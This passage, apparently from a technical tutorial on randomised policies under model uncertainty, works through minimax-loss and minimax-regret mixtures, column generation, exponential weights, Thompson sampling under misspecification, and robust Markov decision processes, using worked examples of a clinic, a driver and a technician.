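Drug C goes from the least likely choice to the most likely when the mixture is chosen to limit regret. This is because C saves at least five days against strain 3, while the choice of drug makes at most three days' difference against either of the other strains. Each mixture also does worse on the other criterion than the best fixed drug, so the clinic has to choose a criterion before computing a mixture.

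The least favourable prior is 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in both cases. It has to make all three drugs equally good, and subtracting the same number from every entry in a column doesn't change which drugs tie.

### What the two criteria assume

Wald's criterion is to minimise the largest expected loss. It counts all harm, including harm that no choice could have prevented. Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's book in 1951, found this too pessimistic and proposed minimising the largest regret instead.

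The difference is clearest when one model gives a bad outcome under every policy. With a fourth strain that lasts 12 days whatever the drug, every policy has a worst-case expected loss of 12 days, so Wald's criterion ranks them all equally. Every drug has zero regret under the new strain, so the regret mixture stays the same. The economists Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye, who study how to allocate treatments on limited evidence, favour regret partly for this reason. If the uncertainty set includes a world in which every treatment fails, the worst-case loss is the same for all rules, including those that ignore the results of a trial.

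Manski's work also deals with a choice between a known treatment and an uncertain one. Suppose the standard treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one cures somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent. Under Wald's criterion, everyone gets the standard treatment. If a share d of patients gets the new treatment instead, the regret is 0.2d if it cures 30 per cent and 0.3(1 − d) if it cures 80 per cent. The larger of these is minimised when they are equal, at d = 0.6. With that split, 1,000 patients miss at most 120 cures, compared with 300 if all of them get the standard treatment and 200 if all get the new one.

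Regret has its own weakness because it depends on which options are listed. Suppose the clinic could also buy drug D, which takes 4 days against strain 1 and 20 days against the other two. Drug D has zero probability in the best mixture under either criterion, but it lowers the best possible result against strain 1 from 7 days to 4, which raises the regret of every other drug there by 3. The regret mixture moves to 3/4 on drug A, nothing on B and 1/4 on C, while the mixture for expected loss doesn't change. A designer who uses regret therefore has to decide which options are realistic enough to include in the comparison.

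### How much mixing can save

Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014) show in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* that, with k models in the set, the best mixture can reduce the largest regret of the best fixed choice by at most a factor of k. The urn with k colours reaches this limit if all its balls share one unknown colour, because naming each colour with equal probability cuts the largest regret from 2 to 2/k. In the clinic the limit is a factor of three, but mixing reduces the largest regret only from 3 to 2.25.

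They also found that mixing can make the computation easier. For many problems, such as finding the shortest path or assigning workers to jobs, nobody knows an efficient way to find the fixed plan whose largest regret is smallest. But there is an efficient way to find the best mixture if the problem is easy to solve when the costs are known. The expected cost of a mixture depends only on how often it uses each item, such as a road or a pairing of worker and job, so the method can work with one probability per item and then turn the answer into a mixture of complete plans. This holds if the uncertainty set is a list of scenarios or a separate range for each cost, but it can fail for more complicated sets.

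### Column generation for long lists

A firm that assigns 100 drivers to 100 routes has more possible plans than it could ever write down (the number has 158 digits). *Column generation* finds the best mixture without listing them all. It starts with a few actions and adds others only when they can help:

1. Start with one action or a handful, for example the best fixed choice.
2. Solve the linear program for those actions, and record the mixture, its worst-case expected loss v and the least favourable prior.
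3. Search the full set for the action with the lowest expected loss under that prior.
4. If this loss is below v, add the action and go back to step 2. If it isn't, stop, because the current mixture is the best over the full set.

Step 3 is an ordinary optimisation problem with known odds, for which a good method often exists already.

In the clinic, the procedure could start with drug A alone, so v is 9. Strains 2 and 3 are equally bad for drug A, and the software may return a prior with all the weight on strain 3, against which drug C does best. Adding C doesn't lower v, because any use of it makes strain 2 worse. But the new prior puts at least 5/6 of its weight on strain 2, and under those odds drug B takes at most 7.5 days. Adding B lowers v to 8.5. All three drugs then tie under the prior, and the search ends. The procedure should therefore continue after a round without improvement,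 until the test in step 4 ends it.

The search in step 3 can still be hard. *Column-Randomized Linear Programs* (2020) proposes sampling the candidate columns at random instead, and examines how far the result can fall short of the true optimum. If the list of models is also too long, the designer can build it up one model at a time, by searching for the model that is worst for the current mixture. *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses such a search for a fixed decision, adding scenarios until none raises the worst case by more than a set threshold.

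### Measured gains

*The value of randomized solutions in mixed-integer distributionally robust optimization problems* (Delage and Saif, 2018) alternated between the two searches and tested the method on artificial problems. The uncertainty set contained every distribution of costs or demand within a chosen distance of the empirical distribution of ten observations.

In *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, Guan and Mišić (2023) used sales records for eleven orange juice brands from a chain of grocery stores near Chicago. Each brand had five possible prices, so there were almost 49 million possible price lists. They fitted two standard demand models, semi-log and log-log, and let the parameters vary within limits.

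| Problem | Source | Improvement over the best fixed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning 100 supply points to 100 demand points | Delage and Saif | Worst-case expected cost 44% lower on average at the best setting, 47% at most |
| Siting facilities without capacity limits, 300 sites | Delage and Saif | At most 1.9% lower |
| Siting facilities with capacity limits, 20 sites | Delage and Saif | At most 3.8% lower |
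| Pricing orange juice, semi-log demand | Guan and Mišić | Worst-case revenue 18% to 48% higher |
| Pricing orange juice, log-log demand | Guan and Mišić | Worst-case revenue 28% to 92% higher |

The gain in the assignment problem is large because a fixed plan uses only 100 of the 10,000 uncertain costs. In the worst distribution, all the error can fall on those 100, whereas a mixture of plans spreads the risk over many more. Delage and Saif expect similar gains in other problems where a plan uses few of many uncertain quantities, such as shortest-path problems.

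The gain from randomising also depends on the size of the uncertainty set. In their experiments, the gain was zero when the set contained only the observed distribution, and it disappeared again when the set became very large. At that extreme, every cost can reach its maximum at once, so the same model is the worst for every plan and a mixture cannot improve on the best single plan.

A designer can estimate the possible gain from randomising before computing a mixture. Delage and Saif proved that, under convex costs and a convex risk measure, this gain can't exceed the improvement from allowing fractional plans, such as opening 40 per cent of a facility. In tests on siting facilities without capacity limits, the bound was always below 2 per cent, so a designer could have skipped computing the mixture. With capacity limits, the bound was far too high to be useful.

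The mixtures for the assignment problem contained 649 plans on average and took over six hours to compute, although the best fixed plan took even longer. The first few rounds typically produced over 90 per cent of the improvement, so stopping early loses little of it. The juice mixtures were simpler. One contained six price lists, each of which set every brand at either its highest or its lowest price.

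In that example, the mixture's worst-case revenue was 60 per cent higher than that of the best fixed price list, but if the fitted demand model was exactly right, the mixture earned 14 per cent less than that list and 40 per cent less than the prices that were best for the fitted model. With the largest uncertainty set, however, the mixture earned more than the robust fixed prices under the fitted model too. Guan and Mišić also tested the method on demand data not used to set the prices. The mixtures earned more than the prices computed from the fitted model alone. They also earned more than the robust fixed prices under semi-log demand, but only roughly matched them under log-log demand.

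### Many cases at once

The guarantee so far applies to average harm. When the same decision comes up many times, the actual total harm also depends on whether the cases share a single random draw.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each choose between the same two actions. One action causes 1 unit of harm and the other causes none, and the harmful action is the same for every copy.

| Rule | Expected total, worst model | Standard deviation | Possible totals |
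|---|---|---|---|
| All copies take the same fixed action | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Each copy tosses its own coin | 500 | 16 | Almost always 450 to 550 |
| One coin decides for all copies | 500 | 500 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Exactly 500 copies take each action | 500 | 0 | 500 |

With a separate coin for each decision, the standard deviation of the total loss is the square root of 1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 16. The chance of losing more than 550 is below one in 1,000, so independent draws limit the actual total loss as well as its average. A single coin shared across all decisions has the same worst-case expected loss but loses everything half the time.

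The draws have to be very nearly independent for this to work. If the losses of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

`√(250 × (1 + 999ρ))`

A correlation of 0.01 raises it from 16 to 52, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 159. Copies that start from the same random seed have a correlation of 1, which is equivalent to sharing one coin.

Splitting the copies among the actions in proportion to their probabilities removes the variation altogether. Guan and Mišić suggest this for shops, where a company with 50 regions can implement a mixture of three price lists with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by using them in 10, 15 and 25 regions. Someone must coordinate the copies, and an opponent who learns which copy takes which action can attack the ones with the wrong action.

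Whether copies should randomise independently depends on how many wrong choices the system can tolerate. If the system fails once more than 600 copies choose wrongly, separate coins make failure almost impossible, while a shared coin causes it half the time. If it fails at 400, separate coins make failure almost certain, while a shared coin still causes it only half the time.

### Exponential weights for repeated decisions

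A designer who decides again and again can also learn from earlier losses. *Exponential weights* is a method that does this without any model of where the losses come from. It needs only losses between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

1. Give each of the N actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an action with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe what every action would have lost in that round.
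4. Multiply each action's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and start the next round.

With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, a good value for η is about 0.136. A loss of 1 in a round then cuts an action's weight by about 13 per cent, and an action that loses nothing keeps its weight.

Regret now means the total loss minus that of the single action that turns out best in hindsight. Two observations about the sum of all weights give a bound on it. The sum starts at N and can never fall below the weight of the best action, which after T rounds is e^(−η × its total loss). But each round also shrinks the sum by a factor of at most e^(−η × expected loss + η²/8), a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. If the method loses much, the sum must therefore shrink a lot, and it can shrink a lot only if the best action has also lost much. Putting the two together gives

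`expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8`

The best η makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √(T ln N / 2). For 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34, or 0.034 per round. It holds for every sequence of losses, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the weights, as long as the opponent doesn't see the draw for the current round.

No deterministic rule can match this. An opponent who knows the rule can predict its next action, and give that action a loss of 1 and the other nine a loss of 0. After 1,000 rounds the rule has lost 1,000. The ten actions' losses also total 1,000, so the best action has lost at most 100. The regret is therefore at least 900, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

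Often a designer learns only the loss of the action she took. A variant of the method then divides that loss by the probability she had of choosing that action, which gives an estimate that is correct on average. The variant's regret bound for the same numbers is about 215.

Exponential weights can also solve loss tables without a linear program. For the clinic's table, the method sets the mixture of drugs in each round, and the worst strain for that mixture determines the losses. After 1,000 rounds, the worst case for the average of all the mixtures is within 0.14 days of the optimum of 8.5 days.

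Low regret doesn't mean low loss, however. If all ten actions are harmful in every round, the method is harmful too, though it does only slightly more harm than the best of them.

### When the true model is not in the set

The clinic's guarantee of 8.5 days covers the three strains in the table. Suppose the patient has an unlisted strain that lasts 14 days with drug A and 8 days with B or C. The mixture then has an expected loss of 11 days, which is better than always using A but worse than always using B or C. Mixing here only averages the losses from the individual drugs, and gives no special protection against unlisted models.

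If the designer had thought of the strain, she could have added it as a fourth column. The best guarantee would then be 9⅓ days, for example with probabilities of 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. Adding the strain weakens her guarantee under the models she already had by 0.83 days, so she shouldn't add every model she can imagine. Small errors are less of a problem, because if every true loss is within half a day of its value under some listed model, the mixture's expected loss can exceed the guarantee by at most half a day.

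In repeated decisions, a wrong set of models can cause lasting harm. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies this for *Thompson sampling*, a popular method that keeps a probability for each candidate model. In each round, it draws a model according to those probabilities, takes the best action under that model and updates the probabilities from the result. This works well if one of the candidates is true.

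They examined what happens with two models and two actions when neither model is true. If the models recommend different actions, there are three possible outcomes:

- Each model's recommended action produces data that favour that model. The method eventually settles on one of them, and chance decides which. If it's the wrong one, the method loses the difference between the two actions in every later round.
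- One model fits the data better whichever action the method takes. The method settles on that model, and its average regret falls to zero if the model recommends the better action.
- Each model's recommended action produces data that favour the other model. The method never settles, and it goes on taking the worse action a fixed share of the time.

Their pricing example illustrates this, here with new numbers. A firm believes that demand at price p is either 12 − p or 8 − p. The first model recommends a price of 6 and the second a price of 4. True demand is 12.5 − 1.5p. At a price of 6 the firm sells 3.5 units on average, which is closer to the second model's prediction of 2 than to the first's 6. At a price of 4 it sells 6.5, which is closer to the first model's 8 than to the second's 4. Charging either price therefore produces evidence for the model that recommends the other, so the firm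 keeps switching and charges each price half the time. A price of 4 earns 26 and a price of 6 earns 21, so the firm loses an average of 2.5 per round compared with always charging 4, however much data it collects.

If true demand is instead 7.5 − 0.5p, charging each price produces evidence that it is the right one. Starting from even odds, the firm has a 50% chance of ending up at a price of 4, which earns 22, while a price of 6 would earn 27.

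Random choice alone therefore doesn't protect the firm. Dai and colleagues point out that the division into cases depends on the models and the true demand. It holds for any rule that chooses from such updated beliefs and keeps giving every action some probability. They also find that with more than two models, a method is less likely to keep switching among all of them forever and more likely to settle on one model or a small group.

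The version of exponential weights that uses only the losses from its own choices would avoid both traps if revenue stays within known limits. It rates each price by the revenue that price has earned, so its average regret falls towards zero whatever the demand curve. But it can't use sales at one price to estimate revenue at another. This hardly matters with two prices, but with the 49 million price lists for orange juice, the method would need far more rounds than any shop will have, so even an imperfect demand model is hard to do without.

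## Computing a randomised policy for a sequence of decisions

In the clinic, the choice of drug for one patient had no effect on the next case, but often an action changes the situation in which the next decision is made. An order placed today affects tomorrow's stock, and a treatment affects the patient's health at the next visit. The designer then needs to choose probabilities for the actions in every situation that can arise, and a wrong model can lead to harm at every step.

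### Robust Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a sequence of decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step, the policy picks an action in the current state. The transition probabilities for that state and action give the chance of each possible next state, and the step may bring a reward. Researchers in this field usually maximise rewards instead of minimising losses, so higher numbers are better in the examples that follow.

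A reward that arrives after t steps counts for γ^t times its size, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The *return* is the sum of all discounted rewards.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, she does not need to randomise, because there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and *stationary*, meaning that it treats a state the same way at every visit.

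A *robust MDP* replaces the known transition probabilities with an uncertainty set. A policy's *guarantee* is its lowest expected return over the models in the set, which is the worst-case expected loss with the sign reversed. Designers often build the set from data, for instance by allowing all probabilities within some distance of the observed frequencies. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that if a set built this way has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true probabilities, the best robust policy has at least a 95 per cent chance of achieving an expected return no lower than its guarantee.

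### Whether one model can spoil every action

Suppose a driver at a depot can take the left road to one market or the right road to another. She earns 1 if the market she reaches is open and nothing if it is closed, then returns to the depot for another trip. Whether choosing by coin toss can help her depends on whether both markets can be closed at once.

If the designer lets each market's probability of being open vary separately from 0 to 1, one allowed model has both markets closed every day. Under that model, every policy, randomised or not, earns 0. This kind of uncertainty set is called *sa-rectangular* (s for state, a for action), because a single model can combine the worst transition probabilities for every action in every state.

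Now suppose that exactly one market is open each day, the left one with probability p and the right one with probability 1 − p. A model that is bad for the left road is then good for the right one. This set of models is *s-rectangular*, meaning that a model can still combine the worst case for one state with the worst case for another, but the actions within a state share the same uncertain number.

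The general argument takes one line. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, and let Q(a, m) be its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state under transition probabilities m. In an sa-rectangular set, each action has its own m, so

`min over all m of Σ π(a) Q(a, m_a) = Σ π(a) [ min over m_a of Q(a, m_a) ]`

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the actions' separate worst cases, so a deterministic policy is as good as any mixture. The sceptical reading of Raiffa's coin led to the same kind of average, but only because the urn's contents could depend on the toss. In the driver's model, the average arises without that dependence, since both markets can be closed before she tosses anything. In an s-rectangular set, the minimum stays outside the sum, and a mixture can benefit from the link between the actions.

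The choice between the two kinds of set should follow from the facts of the problem. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a shop that orders stock without knowing the demand. Customers don't respond to the size of the order, yet an sa-rectangular set allows demand to be low after a large order and high after a small one. Say that a large order loses 4 if demand is low, a small order loses 4 if demand is high, and neither loses anything otherwise. The sa-rectangular set puts the worst-case expected loss of a fair coin at 4, while the s-rectangular set puts it at 2. (A medium order might also lose 2 in both cases, and then the shop could order that and skip the coin.)

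Randomisation does not always help when the uncertainty in different states is linked. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) studies models in which a few uncertain factors drive all the transitions, as a disease might affect patients in every state of health. Each action's transition probabilities are a fixed weighted average of the factors, and the factors vary independently. The worst version of each factor is then the worst for every action that uses it, so one model is again the worst for all actions and a deterministic policy suffices.

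| Uncertainty set | What the worst model can combine | Policy that suffices for discounted returns |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | The worst case for every action in every state | Stationary and deterministic |
| Independent factors | The worst case for every factor | Stationary and deterministic |
| s-rectangular and convex | The worst case for every state, with its actions tied | Stationary, but may have to randomise |
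| Any other | Depends on the set | May have to randomise and use the past |

A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of the models in it.

### Tossing once and then learning

The driver's problem is Grand-Clément's first example, retold with markets and roads. Suppose γ = 0.9 and she knows that the same market is open every day but not which one, so p is either 0 or 1. She reaches a market after one step and is back at the depot after two. Her first trip can therefore earn 0.9, her second 0.729, and all trips together 4.74.

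If she always takes the same road, she may find a closed market every time, so her guarantee is 0. If she tosses a fair coin before every trip, she finds an open market half the time whichever model is true, and her guarantee is 2.37, the highest any stationary policy can achieve.

She can do much better by remembering what happened. Suppose she tosses the coin only for the first trip. If she finds the market open, she keeps to that road; otherwise she takes the other road from then on. The first trip earns 0.45 on average and all later trips succeed, so her guarantee is 4.29. Such a policy is *history-dependent*, because its choice at the depot depends on earlier events as well as on the current state.

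Most of this gain comes from her memory. If she takes the left road first instead of tossing a coin, and then learns in the same way, she loses at most the first trip and her guarantee is 3.84. Tossing the coin adds only the remaining 0.45.

### Allowing every model in between

Learning works so well because one trip reveals p. If p can instead be any number from 0 to 1, the allowed models include p = 1/2, where each market is open on a random half of the days. Under that model, every trip has an even chance of success whatever the driver has seen and whichever road she takes, so every policy has an expected return of 2.37. No policy can therefore guarantee a higher expected return, and tossing a coin before every trip guarantees that much.

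Grand-Clément proves that for any convex s-rectangular set, no history-dependent policy has a better guarantee than the best stationary one. Learning could raise the guarantee for the set with only p = 0 and p = 1 because that set is s-rectangular but not convex.

The conditions may also change between trips. The last column of this table assumes that before each trip, someone who knows the policy and has watched the earlier trips chooses which market will open, without seeing the toss.

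| Policy | p is 0 or 1 and stays fixed | p is anywhere from 0 to 1 and stays fixed | The open market can change before each trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left and right in turn | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Left first, then learn | 3.84 | 2.34 | 0 |
| Coin before every trip | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Coin once, then learn | 4.29 | 2.37 | 0.45 |

The best guarantee is 2.37 in both of the last two columns. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that, in a convex s-rectangular set with discounted returns, the best guarantee is always the same whether the model stays fixed or changes in response to past events.

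But the individual policies differ greatly. In the middle column, the driver could do without randomness and lose almost none of her guarantee, because learning from a fixed left turn guarantees 2.34. In the last column, only a fresh toss before every trip preserves her guarantee, and the policies that learn do badly because someone can exploit what they have learned. A designer considering dropping randomness should therefore ask whether the conditions can change between visits, and whether anyone who might change them knows her policy.

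The guarantee can also depend on whether the set includes the models between p = 0 and p = 1. Adding them does not change the guarantee for a stationary policy in an s-rectangular set, because that policy's worst case is at one of the ends, but it can cut the guarantee almost in half for a policy that learns. A designer who knows that one of two models is true should therefore keep those two rather than replace them with an interval for convenience.

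### A best probability of √3 − 1

The fair coin suits the driver because her two roads are symmetrical, but another of Grand-Clément's examples lacks this symmetry. A technician wants to start a machine that earns 1 per step for ever once it is running. At γ = 1/2, a running machine is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. Method A starts it with probability p and method B with probability 1 − p, where p can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If B works, it also brings a bonus of 1. If a method fails, the technician tries again one step later.

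Let x be the probability that she picks method A at each attempt, and v her expected return. If p = 1, only A works. Picking A gives her a running machine one step later, which is worth 1 today. Picking B leaves her where she started, one step later, which is worth v/2 today. So v = x + (1 − x)v/2, which gives v = 2x/(1 + x). If p = 0, only B works, and picking it returns 2, including the bonus. Then v = 2(1 − x) + xv/2, which gives v = 4(1 − x)/(2 − x).

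Her guarantee is the smaller of the two returns, because the values of p in between give returns in between. It is highest where they are equal:

`2x/(1 + x) = 4(1 − x)/(2 − x), so x² + 2x − 2 = 0 and x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73`

With this probability she guarantees about 0.85. If she always uses the same method, the machine may never start, so each stationary deterministic policy guarantees 0. Choosing by a fair coin guarantees 0.67, so even a crude mixture achieves most of the gain.

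The technician picks A, the less rewarding method, more often. She loses more by using A mistakenly, because this delays a return of 2 rather than 1, but she needs enough attempts with A to protect herself if only A works. The exact probability is irrational even though every number in the problem is simple, but this doesn't matter in practice because software computes an approximation.

A least favourable model again confirms the answer. If p is also √3 − 1, both methods have an expected return of 0.85, and so does any policy that combines them, with or without learning. Therefore, no policy can guarantee more than 0.85.

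### Robust value iteration

Large problems have no neat equation to solve, but *robust value iteration* finds the best policy for any convex s-rectangular set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that this approach extends from sa-rectangular to s-rectangular sets, where the policy may have to randomise. It improves an estimate of each state's value until the estimates settle:

1. Give every state a starting value, for example 0.
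2. For each state, make a table with one row per action and one column per extreme model of that state. Fill in each cell with the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows, using the current estimates.
3. Find the mixture of rows whose lowest column average is as high as possible. Record that average as the state's new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ). All values are then within ε of the true ones.
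5. In each state, use the mixture from the final round.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 compute

`new v(s) = max over π, min over P in the set for s, of Σ_a π(a) Σ_s' P(s' | a) [ r(s, a, s') + γ v(s') ]`

where s' is the next state and r the reward. The optimisation in step 3 is the linear program that solved the clinic's table, with rewards in place of losses. A set defined by a distance from estimated probabilities can have infinitely many extreme models, so it calls for a different solver. Li and colleagues point to efficient methods for this from Ho and others.

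The technician has only one state with a decision to make. If v is its current value, and the running machine has its known value of 2, her table is

| | Only A works (p = 1) | Only B works (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | v/2 |
| Method B | v/2 | 2 |

Starting from v = 0, the method proceeds as follows.

| Round | Value at the start | Best probability of A | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
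| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.728 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.838 | 0.731 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.732 | 0.845 |

The first round leaves out everything after a failed attempt. Later rounds include further attempts, which makes a failure less harmful and moves the mixture towards method A.

The values converge because each round multiplies any error in the next state's value by γ, so the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its size. By Grand-Clément's bound, if the first round changes the values by at most 1, getting them within 0.01 takes at most 70 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 922 at γ = 0.99.

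A policy computed from approximate values can be further from optimal than the values are. If the values are within ε of optimal, the policy's shortfall is at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99. A designer who wants a firm guarantee should therefore set ε well below the error she can accept, or compute the final policy's worst-case return. For an s-rectangular set, computing that return means solving an ordinary MDP in which the opponent's "actions" are the allowed transition probabilities.

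The mixtures also tend to contain few actions. Grand-Clément also showed that a state with d independent uncertain numbers never requires more than d + 1 actions. The driver and the technician each face one uncertain number, so they would need at most two actions even if twenty were available.

Estimating the transition probabilities can take a lot of data. Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples a designer needs when she draws transitions from a simulator. The bound is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, to 1/ε², and to 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Halving the permitted error ε therefore multiplies the bound by four, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

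### How much randomising gains over deterministic policies

The large gain from randomising, from 0 to 0.85, depends on an extreme uncertainty set in which each method may never work. The gain is smaller if the technician can narrow the range of p.

| Range of p | Best guarantee with one fixed method | Best guarantee with a mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.85 | From nothing |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.67 (method B) | 0.85 | 27% |
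| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 (method A) | 0.85 | 13% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.14 (method B) | 1.14 | None |

In the first three rows, the range includes the value of p, about 0.73, at which the two methods are equally good. In the last row it doesn't, and method B is better under every allowed model. If the technician kept using the mixture there, her guarantee would fall from 1.14 to 0.85.

The fixed methods are also a weak standard of comparison, because she could alternate between A and B. If p stays the same throughout, alternating guarantees 0.80 without randomness, since she loses only every other attempt if one method never works. But if p can change between attempts in response to her schedule, alternating guarantees nothing, while the mixture still guarantees 0.85.

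If the decision arises only once, a deterministic policy can't alternate or learn. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) give an example in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* where choosing between two actions by a fair coin toss guarantees 1/2, while either action alone guarantees 0. They note that in their model the ratio between the best randomised and the best deterministic guarantee can be arbitrarily large.

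All these gains come from small problems constructed or calculated by hand, so they don't show how often randomising helps in practice. Goyal and Grand-Clement report numerical experiments, but these compare uncertainty sets. In two examples, their deterministic policy for a set with shared factors achieved a higher reward under the estimated model than the robust policy for an s-rectangular set, and also did better in their empirical tests. Using a set that reflects how the uncertainties are related may therefore help more than allowing the policy to randomise.

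### Where the method breaks down

Robust value iteration assumes that the worst case can be found separately for each state. If a model that is bad in one state must be good in another, there may be no single model that produces all of these worst cases, and the computed guarantee is then too low.

Grand-Clément shows how such a tie can affect the policy. In a simplified version of one of his examples, the first state gives an average reward of 1 − p. In the second state, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2p − 1. The same unknown p, between 0 and 1, governs both states, and only the first reward counts. Someone who always starts in the second state should take the safe action, because the risky one could lose 1. But if a coin toss decides where she starts, the risky action can help, because its reward is highest when p is high and the first state's reward is low. Taking it half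 the time raises her worst-case average reward from 0 to 0.25. The best choice in the second state therefore depends on how likely she was to start in the first, so no policy is best for all starting probabilities.

For general sets, even finding the guarantee of a given policy is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and others that connects the task to a classic puzzle about routes. In an example with 20 towns linked by one-way roads, a traveller earns a reward of 1 at every visit to her home town and has no decisions to make. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities that use only existing roads and for which the probabilities of moving into each town, from all towns, also sum to 1. In the worst case, she visits home as rarely as possible. If there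 is a tour that visits every town exactly once, the worst case is that she reaches home only every 20 steps, for a return of 1.14 at γ = 0.9. If there is no such tour, the return is always higher. Anyone who can compute the worst case can therefore tell whether the tour exists, which is known to be an NP-hard problem.

A designer may instead care about the average reward over an unlimited time, without discounting the future. For this problem, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that sa-rectangular sets still have an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. For s-rectangular sets, there may be no optimal policy, because policies can get ever closer to the best possible average without any of them reaching it. When an optimal policy does exist, it may have to randomise and depend on the past.

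Setting γ very close to 1 doesn't fully avoid this. A convex s-rectangular set has an optimal stationary policy for every γ below 1, but it may have no single policy that stays optimal for all γ close enough to 1. The result can therefore still depend on a discount factor that has no natural meaning in the application. Grand-Clément and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer sa-rectangular sets. The shop's example favours s-rectangular sets, because the easier calculation with sa-rectangular sets is little help if it guards against demand that reacts to the order.

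### Deterministic policies with an uncertainty budget

Some designers want a deterministic policy because it is easier to explain and certify. An sa-rectangular set would give them one, but it assumes everything can go wrong at once. Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a compromise called "lightning does not strike twice", which allows at most k parts of the model to deviate from their estimated values. The manager's five projects had a similar limit on the total error.

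Restricting the designer to deterministic policies makes the computation harder. Mannor and colleagues showed that a designer can compute the best randomised policy efficiently if only the final rewards are uncertain. Wu and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two stages and a single reward that can deviate. Mastin and colleagues similarly found that a mixture of plans can be easier to compute than the best fixed plan.

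For that two-stage case, Wu and colleagues offer a fast method that achieves at least about a fifth of the best deterministic guarantee. With more stages and deviations, they show that no fast method can ensure any fixed fraction of that guarantee unless NP-hard problems can be solved fast. The problem is even harder when transitions are uncertain, because with only two deviations it is NP-hard to tell whether any deterministic policy guarantees more than zero. A designer with a large problem may therefore have to choose between a deterministic policy of unknown quality and a randomised one.

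### Trading the guarantee against expected performance

A policy with the best guarantee may do poorly under the model that the designer thinks most likely. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore maximise a weighted sum of the two:

`λ × (return under the estimated model) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case return)`

If only the rewards are uncertain, and independently in each state, their method finds the best policies for all weights λ in a single calculation. The designer can then look at the whole curve before choosing a compromise.

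One test of this method uses a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it ages. The owner can replace it at a known cost or keep it at an uncertain running cost. The policy that is best for the estimated costs has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most robust policy lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, to 25.68, but raises the expected cost by 1.97, to 18.76.

Here, randomising can't lower the worst case below that of the most robust deterministic policy, because high running costs are the worst case for every policy. But choosing between the two policies with a fair coin toss at the outset gives an expected cost of about 17.78 and a worst-case cost of 27.48, each halfway between the two policies' costs. The curve Xu and Mannor compute is at least as good as this at every point.

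When transitions are uncertain, the best compromise between reward under the estimated model and reward in the worst case can depend on how the process reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's example, which weights the two criteria equally, the last decision is between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 8 under the estimated model and 4 in the worst case. On one path, the process reaches this decision under both models, so the gamble scores 8 + 4 = 12 against 5 + 5 = 10. On the other path, the process reaches it only in the worst case, because the estimated model leads elsewhere. Only the worst-case rewards then count, and the certain 5 beats the gamble's 4. The best policy must therefore depend on the path, which Xu and Mannor warn can make large problems intractable.

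### Choosing among equally robust policies

Often several policies share the best guarantee, and a solver may return any of them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice can matter, using an example where one action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ. Here ξ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action ever reaches that state, so every policy has the same guarantee of 0. For every other ξ, the second action is better. At γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.25, its expected return is 4.50, compared with 2.90 for the first action and 3.80 for choosing between them with a fair coin.

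Abate and colleagues call a policy *best-effort* if no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. They prove that the s-rectangular problems they study always have a best-effort policy with the best worst-case guarantee, and they find one with little more computation than robust value iteration. In the example, only the second action is best-effort, so a solver that returned the coin would add randomness that gives no protection.

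They compare only stationary policies, but the same test is useful for the driver. If p is fixed but could be anything from 0 to 1, tossing a coin before every trip guarantees an expected return of 2.37, and so does tossing once and then learning. The two policies also perform equally well at p = 1/2. At p = 0.9, however, the driver who learns has an expected return of 3.60, while the one who keeps tossing still gets 2.37.

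## Adding noise to controllers and trained agents

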